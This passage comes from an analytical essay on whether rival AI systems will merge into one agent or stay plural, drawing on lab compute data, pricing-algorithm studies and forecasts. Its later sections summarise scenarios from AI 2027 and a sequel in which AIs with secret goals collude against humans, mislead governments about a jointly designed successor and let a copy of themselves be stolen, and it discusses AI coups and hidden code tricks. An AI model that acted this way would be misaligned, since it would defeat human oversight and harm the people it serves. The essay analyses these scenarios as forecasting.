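The models may have looked more cooperative than they are because they were familiar with the prisoner's dilemma. Their training data contains a great deal of human writing about the game, including the advice to cooperate first and then copy the other player. Tewolde and colleagues got their best results in that game and suspect that familiarity is one reason. Cooperation failed in the less familiar coin game, which fits this explanation, although that game is also harder to play.

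The mediator came closest to a merger, but it took over only one decision at a time, and a player who disliked the result could refuse to use the mediator in the next game. No agent in these experiments was asked to give up its resources and separate existence for good.

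## What today's AI industry and agent markets show

The companies that build AI models are today's closest equivalent to the founders of a merger. They own or control resources, compete with one another and could in principle combine. Their systems have also begun to buy, sell and set prices on behalf of different owners.

### How close the leading developers are

*Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), a report by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, states that only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model scoring above 50 on the company's Intelligence Index in early June 2026. By mid-July, Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z AI had one too. Over those six weeks, the lead of the top model, Claude Fable 5, shrank from four points to one. For most of the time since late 2022, only one or two developers had been at the frontier at once.

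First place then changed hands several times. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew level with Claude Fable 5.1 in early September. In its later rankings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in late September and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took it in late October. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached second place in mid-November.

The research group Epoch AI finds a similar pattern in its own index. GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, but the uncertainty range for each was more than ten points wide, so the index could not show which model was better.

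Both indexes mostly cover models that outsiders can test, so if a developer had a much stronger unreleased model, they would show only how far ahead its released models were.

The one gap that may have widened is between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, a difference too small to establish a trend. The lag is longer for some skills, at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a UK government estimate of four to seven months, but also a narrowing gap in cybersecurity.

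Such lags limit how long a leader can keep an ability to itself. If they stay this short, within a year many owners will be able to run a system about as good as today's best. By then the leader may have something better. Epoch AI equates the average lag in early 2026 with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Companies whose models get similar test scores can also have very different resources. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models had almost disappeared. Yet China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

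### Who uses the computers and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five large US developers were using at the end of 2025. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. The last column gives each developer's share of the total for the five.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the five |
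|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

No developer dominates. A standard measure, the inverse of the sum of the squared shares, gives the number of equal-sized rivals that would be just as concentrated. Here it is about 4.5, close to the maximum of five.

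Even a merger of all five frontier labs would not have produced anything like a singleton. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models and other uses, such as recommending videos.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the strongest developers, own very little of the hardware they use. They rent this resource, the one they need most, from cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

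In 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center, Colossus 1, and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s, roughly half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. Rivals can shift computing power to whoever will pay most for it without merging their companies or their goals. This supports the view that AI agents could trade instead of merging, but courts can enforce this contract, and the most powerful agents might have no court that could enforce theirs.

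The balance may not last. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which lets it buy or rent a larger share of the world's chips. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of all AI computing power and expand a third faster than the world total. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. At that point they could expand only as fast as the industry produced chips.

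### Agents that deal with other companies' systems

Some products already divide work between models from rival developers. GitHub's Copilot Fusion assigns programming work to both Anthropic and OpenAI models. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis (2026), it scored two points below Claude Opus 5.5 running in Anthropic's own tool, at half the cost per task. But GitHub's software directs both models, and they do not negotiate with each other, so this is closer to a single system using models from different suppliers than to trade between independent agents.

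Pricing software comes closer to independent agents dealing with one another. Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which separate algorithms, each designed to maximize its own profit, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German gas stations, which began to adopt algorithmic pricing in 2017.

Such collusion gives sellers part of what they would gain by merging. In the earlier market with three identical firms, acting as a monopoly raises total profit by a third. The firms could earn the same total without transferring any assets if each produced a third of the monopoly's output, though customers would pay more than if the firms competed.

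The agents may not be colluding on purpose. One explanation is that the algorithms experiment too little. One that has settled on a high price and rarely tries a lower one may never learn that undercutting its rivals would be more profitable. In one study that Hadfield and Koh describe, forcing the algorithms to experiment more pushed prices back toward the competitive level. More capable agents might therefore collude less, because they would notice the chance to undercut, but they might also collude more reliably, by working out how to punish a rival that cuts its price.

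Separate agents can also destroy value when they bargain. An owner may do better by sending a negotiator that rejects some deals the owner would accept, and AI makes such negotiators easy to build. Suppose two companies can share 100 units if they agree. If one programs its agent to refuse anything below 60 and the other stays flexible, the first can get 60. If both program their agents this way, no deal is possible and both get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could become a race to the bottom. A merged agent would avoid the problem, but so would an agreement between the owners to limit their agents' minimum demands.

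Some agents also bargain much better than others, according to an experiment Hadfield and Koh cite. An owner whose agent keeps losing to a better negotiator has good reason to switch to the model that negotiator uses, which would reduce the variety of agents in the market.

In Project Vend, an early test of an agent running a whole business, Anthropic let a 2025 model make every key decision for a small shop. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that the model failed to make a profit and made some comically bad choices. An agent that cannot run a shop is not competent to judge whether to merge with another agent, although newer models may do better.

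### Many agents, few models

The number of AI agents can greatly overstate their variety. A million shopping agents could serve a million different people and still run on four models.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which can distort prices. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Agents that run on the same model can break the condition of independence. Suppose each of n agents estimates a product's value with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then

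σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If ρ is 0.25, the average of a million agents' estimates is about as accurate as the average of four independent ones. Adding more agents hardly helps, because all the agents share part of their error.

The number of owners still matters for plurality, since agents that run on one model may pursue different goals for different owners. But a developer that updates a widely used model can change the behavior of all these agents at once. Open-weight models offer some protection, because an owner can keep running an old version or retrain it.

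### Have computers made firms larger?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose model predicts that AI will favor central ownership, also collected evidence on whether earlier information technology has made the economy more concentrated. In US retail, the combined market share of the four largest firms rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter in 2017.

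Computers helped large chains manage many stores from the center. Walmart began to link all its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Central managers then decided which items each store would stock and how much of each.

Concentration has also risen elsewhere, but more slowly. Across the US private sector, the average share of the four largest firms in an industry has grown by 5–8 percentage points since the late 1990s. The ten largest US companies make up about 38% of the stock market's total value, twice their share in 2010. Private-equity firms have also combined many businesses. Purchases meant to enlarge a company they already owned rose from 43% of all buyouts in 2002 to almost 72% in 2020.

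Several studies connect the trend to technology. Firms that invest more in information technology become larger, and big investments in software predict later gains in market share. Because the investment comes first, the link is less likely to exist simply because large firms have more money to spend on computers, though other causes, such as better management, could also explain it.

Most of this growth is in sales rather than headcount, so headcount is a poor measure of whether AI makes firms larger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicts billion-dollar companies with one employee. Such a company would look tiny in employment statistics even if it dominated its market.

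These figures support the prediction that cheaper information processing favors larger firms, but they are much weaker evidence that firms would combine into one. The share of the four largest retailers has grown by about half a percentage point a year. At that rate they would need more than a century to take over the whole market, and they would still be four separate firms. National figures can also exaggerate the loss of competition. Much of the rise in retail concentration came from chains expanding into new areas, and a chain that opens in a town with two shops may give customers there a third choice.

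Nearly all of this change happened before AI could take over much managerial work. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

### Close rivals early in a race

Owners, investors and regulators, not AI agents, decide whether today's AI systems and companies merge. A shopping agent cannot transfer its owner's assets to a joint successor, and Claude and GPT cannot decide to combine Anthropic with OpenAI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that competition law can keep firms apart even when a larger firm would be more efficient. Two AI companies may also stay separate because their executives want to keep their jobs or expect a court to block a merger. Neither reason would necessarily apply to advanced AIs that controlled their own resources.

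The number of rivals near the frontier is also weak evidence, because several close rivals are likely at this stage whether plurality lasts or not. Suppose a forecaster thinks that several close rivals would be 90% likely in 2026 if plurality is going to last, and 75% likely if one agent will eventually absorb the rest. If the forecaster initially considered the two outcomes equally likely, seeing several close rivals should raise the probability of lasting plurality only from 50% to about 55%.

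Leads have shortened since GPT-4, which is somewhat more informative. If small advantages quickly snowballed, we would expect leads to grow. But rivals have so far been able to hire similar researchers and rent similar chips. If AI systems come to do most AI research, the developer with the best system could improve it faster than rivals could improve theirs.

Two AI companies can look evenly matched for a while even though one is growing faster. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If their computing power grew at those rates from its level at the end of 2025, Anthropic would draw even with OpenAI after about 16 months and have twice as much computing power within another two and a half years.

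## Forecasts and stated positions on one agent or many

Several researchers have predicted how powerful AIs will deal with one another. Their opinions deserve some weight because they have thought for years about situations that nobody can yet test. But they are a small group who read and respond to one another's work, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent forecasters would be.

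### Why some expect rival AIs to unite

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky writes that any system of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people try to play the agents off against each other. If there were 20 superintelligences with different utility functions, he thinks the natural outcome would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that humans could not take part because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

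Behaving as a single agent requires much more than cooperating against humanity. Twenty AIs could work together to shut humans out and still compete with each other over everything else. AIs could do either without handing their resources to a joint successor.

Assadi describes the usual reasoning behind such claims. An AI could modify itself so that it is certain to reward those who help it and punish those who harm it, then share its code to prove this. He is not fully convinced, partly because neural networks are hard to read. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2023, compares AIs that read each other's code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. Assadi allows that AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to read, because this would help them make deals.

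Readable code can also deceive an inspector. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write software that looked harmless to expert judges but secretly cheated. In the contest's scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle nuclear weapons, and the software was supposed to confirm that an object was a real weapon. The winning program changed how many bytes of data it analyzed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A country could then get credit for destroying fake weapons and keep the real ones. A programming language that allows formal proofs might have blocked this trick, but the parties could still misunderstand what a proven program does. Advanced AIs would be better than the people in the contest at both finding and inventing such tricks.

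Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has given several reasons in online discussions for expecting AIs to coordinate better than humans. He argues that humans are probably far from the best possible coordinators, so AIs should eventually surpass them at coordination, as at other skills. AIs may also have methods that humans lack, such as reading source code. Human societies have become better at coordinating over time, and he expects AI to continue the trend. He also argues that even AIs only somewhat smarter and more rational than people could probably organize a coup, since people have organized many.

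He illustrates the trend with examples in which the losing side is surprised. A tiger attacks one hunter-gatherer and finds the whole band fighting back. Later, hunter-gatherers who raid a village face professional soldiers funded by thousands of farmers. But the winners in these examples, like the European empires, did not make peace among themselves. A reader suggested that groups that coordinate better may also face harder problems, because they live in a larger and more complicated world.

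Kokotajlo suggested in reply, with less confidence, that the remaining conflicts might become gentler. AIs might fight mostly through hacking and propaganda, and the loser might surrender quickly and keep a smaller share of influence. If so, they would waste less on conflict and have less to gain by merging.

Another online critic doubted that AIs with different owners would be transparent to one another. Companies would probably use other AIs to oversee their own, and they have good reason to hide their systems from competitors. This is a serious obstacle while owners are in control, but it would matter less once AIs could choose what to reveal.

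### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, describes in more detail how two rival AIs might merge. Agent-5 belongs to a fictional American company and DeepCent-2 to a Chinese one. Both secretly have goals that their developers did not intend. In 2028 they agree to support each other against humans, while each persuades its own government to build new weapons.

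A year later the two countries make peace. The AIs propose replacing themselves with a new system, Consensus-1, which they will design together. Governments believe its goal will be for both countries to flourish, but its real goal is a compromise between the two AIs' goals. This is the kind of merger Dai described, and it leaves Consensus-1 without a rival.

The handover is safer than having each side transfer its assets to a common pool. Each country keeps its data centers and replaces the old AI on its own chips. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing power, and one side breaks the deal when both have replaced 30%. The cheater has 70 units left to fight the 30 it has already converted and all 100 on the other side. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power, the cheater's chance has fallen from 50% at the start to 35%. After both sides have replaced 60%,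 it is 20%. Either side could hide a data center, but the converted systems would search for it.

This calculation assumes that the converted chips keep working when their former owner turns against them, but an owner that still controls the power supply might switch them off. Both sides also have to be sure that Consensus-1 will pursue the compromise. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this impossible today. They expect it to be easy once developers can reliably give a superintelligence a chosen goal, because a method that makes an AI follow its developer's instructions could also make it follow a treaty. But one party could still hide a flaw in the shared design, as the winner of the programming contest did.

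*AI 2027 Response*, an online critique, calls the cooperation between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 implausible because the two AIs are so unequal and bargaining is difficult. In the scenario, Agent-5 soon far surpasses human geniuses in every field, while DeepCent-2 starts 2028 only mildly superhuman. A much stronger AI might prefer to wait and win outright. But DeepCent-2 has something to offer, since it alone understands what Agent-5 is doing and could try to warn humans. The critique also objects that the scenario has only two main powers, although several other American companies would probably remain important.

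The scenario is a best guess, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises (role-playing games like military war games) and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and say they were not aiming for any particular ending. The scenario is therefore some evidence that a merger looks natural to well-informed people who think through the details. But each step depends on earlier guesses, so the whole story is much less likely than any single part.

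### A sequel in which the AIs stay separate

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up on the AI Futures blog, starts with a closer race, in which three American companies are within about a month of one another. It includes two deals between AIs, neither of which combines their goals.

The first is between Agent-4, an American AI that lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and Deep-1, the leading Chinese AI. They form something like a merged company of hundreds of thousands of instances of both. Each would still betray the other if it could seize power alone, and they keep cooperating only because neither can.

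Later, Agent-4 and Deep-1, now called Deep-2, negotiate with Elara-3, an American AI that does share its developers' goals. They agree that Deep-2 will get half of outer space and that Agent-4 and Elara-3 will get a quarter each. The three AIs design a new Consensus-1 to enforce both this division and a public arms treaty. The new Consensus-1 resembles a government more than a merged agent, because each AI continues to pursue its own goals with its own share.

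The terms give Agent-4 and Deep-2 75% of space, even though they put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. Elara-3 accepts this because it cares much more than they do about avoiding death and destruction. In Alexander's example of the paperclip and thumbtack AIs, the weights depended only on who would win a war. If they also depend on who fears war more, an AI that hates destruction has a reason to hide this, or to avoid negotiating until it is much stronger.

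Setting up the enforcer takes a lot of time and computing power. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the AIs need nearly a year to manufacture chips that can run only the enforcer. Until the first ones are ready, countries shut down about 90% of AI computing power and inspect the rest. A four-month shutdown would lose about 30% of one year's computing (0.9 × 4/12).

The sequel's author first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it enforced a treaty that served many nations, and ran into problems with both. He doesn't know whether those problems reflect something real or his own lack of imagination, since he borrowed the idea from *AI 2027*. He also thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into world war, and says he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to work out.

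In comments published with the scenario, Kokotajlo says the events feel "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes them seriously because similar things happen "quite often" in his group's tabletop exercises. These exercises provide rough forecasting data, but the players are human and may start with the same ideas about AI deals. The exercises are better evidence that a grand bargain is a natural move than that AIs could enforce one.

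### The argument that change will be gradual

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies the economic effects of AI, agrees that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans. But he thinks this ability will grow in small steps and that AIs will not gain it automatically by becoming smarter than people. He expects humans to hand over control of the world when AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than humans. A perfectly united coalition of AIs would then be a problem only after humans are no longer in charge.

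Until then, Barnett expects law, compromise and trade to hold up fairly well among agents with different goals and amounts of power. Even a very powerful agent usually does better by working within a legal system than by going to war. He also thinks some agents can coordinate especially well with one another without bringing down the legal system.

A critic replied that gradual progress can still end with advanced AIs acting as a single agent, and that the clumsiness of current AIs is weak evidence about future ones. Barnett answered that the path matters because, if AI power becomes concentrated step by step, people can see the danger coming and pull back before the harm is too great.

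The critic is right about where gradual progress could lead, and Barnett's argument is mostly about what happens on the way. But smooth progress in ability can still produce a sudden change in behavior. Suppose conflict uses up 10% of two rivals' resources each year, while the extra losses inside a merged agent would start at 20% a year and fall by one percentage point every year. Merging would leave the rivals worse off for the first ten years and better off after that. People who tracked only the number of mergers would get no warning of the change, but anyone measuring the internal losses would see it approaching.

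A 2019 opinion on Dai's *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, published in a newsletter that Shah edited, also predicts gradual change. It assumes that AI will not alter long-term trends without specific evidence that it will. Most technologies have not disrupted trends in how people settle conflicts, some of which go back centuries, so cooperation should become easier without departing radically from the past. In an exchange with Dai about large organizations, however, Shah himself agreed that military rivalry would encourage central control.

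In the discussion that followed, the opinion's writer questioned whether cooperation gives agents a competitive advantage, since in biological evolution an organism that benefits from cooperation without contributing does better than one that contributes. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, such as a jointly built successor. If such a mechanism works, free riders lose their advantage, so the disagreement again depends on whether AIs can verify what they build.

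Kokotajlo and the opinion's writer both think human cooperation has increased over time, but they expect different outcomes. Speed may explain part of the difference. Ten doublings of the economy take about 150 years at today's pace but ten months in Hanson's emulation economy. If cooperation improves with each doubling, the existing trend could transform the world within a year.

### Assadi's three ways to stop competition

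Assadi asks whether anyone will choose the direction of the future. In what he calls an "evolutionary future", competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which fed more people from the same land, so farmers could outnumber hunter-gatherers and drive them out. Early farmers were sicker and more poorly fed than the people they replaced, but no one could choose between the two ways of life for all of humanity.

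He discusses three ways to prevent such a future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that give an advantage but that people don't want. Countries might form one voluntarily, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country that now has 15% to, say, 95%.
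- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Independent parties can sometimes police themselves. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licenses and divided the sea into numbered spots. They drew lots for a starting place and moved over by one spot each day. Future rivals might jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement between them.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** A group that is safe from attack can ignore its competitors. Before farming peoples had good ships, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands had this kind of protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another.

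If all three fail, Assadi thinks it is difficult to see how anyone could stop competition from deciding the future. This gives him a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defense, given neither of the others).

If each condition has a 50% chance of holding when the earlier ones fail, the chance that none holds is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. With an 80% chance for each, it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Assadi wants to show that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three conditions to dismiss the possibility. He does not argue for particular numbers.

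The result is a lower bound because the conditions make it possible to control competition but don't guarantee that it will be controlled. A world government might permit harmful competition, or break up. With the 50% figures, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one condition holds. If competition still decided the future in a fifth of those cases, the total probability would be 12.5% + 17.5% = 30%. Assadi adds that the estimate should be lower if humans might go extinct, or uncontrolled AIs might seize power, before competition runs its course. A 10% chance of that would reduce the 12.5% to 11.25%.

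His model is about competitive pressure and contains little about merging. He counts a compromise between the dominant actors as a chosen future, even if it leaves none of them fully satisfied, so a merger on agreed terms would count as chosen too. Many separate agents could also escape competition through treaties or strong defenses. With the 50% figures, there is a 50% chance of world government, 25% of strong coordination without one, 12.5% of strong defense alone and 12.5% of none of the three. Only the first outcome has a central government, and the people and AIs under it could still keep their own goals.

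### When does a group count as one agent?

Some of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what "one agent" means. The table separates two questions that the forecasts often run together.

| Expected arrangement | Do separate goals remain? | Is there one authority at the top? |
|---|---|---|
| A joint successor replaces both AIs, as in *AI 2027* | No | Yes |
| Three AIs live under an enforcer, as in the 2026 sequel | Yes | Yes |
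| AIs cooperate with each other but not with humans, as Yudkowsky expects | Yes | Not necessarily |
| AIs trade and compromise under law, as Barnett expects | Yes | Not necessarily |

Bostrom's definition of a singleton fits the first two arrangements, but only the first is a merger in Dai's sense. A forecaster who expects a binding treaty could therefore describe the same outcome as "one agent" or "many agents". Assadi is similarly unsure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the states shared only a loose confederation.

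How a group responds to a disobedient member helps show whether it has one authority or several. If the others must decide each time whether to punish the member, they are still separate powers. If an enforcer can overpower any member, as Consensus-1 probably could because it runs on most of the world's chips, the group has a single authority. Whether the members have also merged depends on how they use their resources when everyone obeys. In the sequel, each AI uses its share of space for its own purposes, so their goals remain separate.

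Other disagreements are about facts. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo expect advanced AIs to find ways to trust one another, while Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favor transparency over deception. There is not yet a reliable method for proving what goal a neural network pursues. If an AI could use one to prove its goals to a rival, the case for merging would be considerably stronger.

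The forecasts also cover very different periods. Barnett focuses mainly on the time before humans hand over control, and *AI 2027* covers only a few years after AIs become superhuman. Assadi looks much further ahead, noting that a world government could last a million years before breaking up into competing states and still have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time that Earth will support life.
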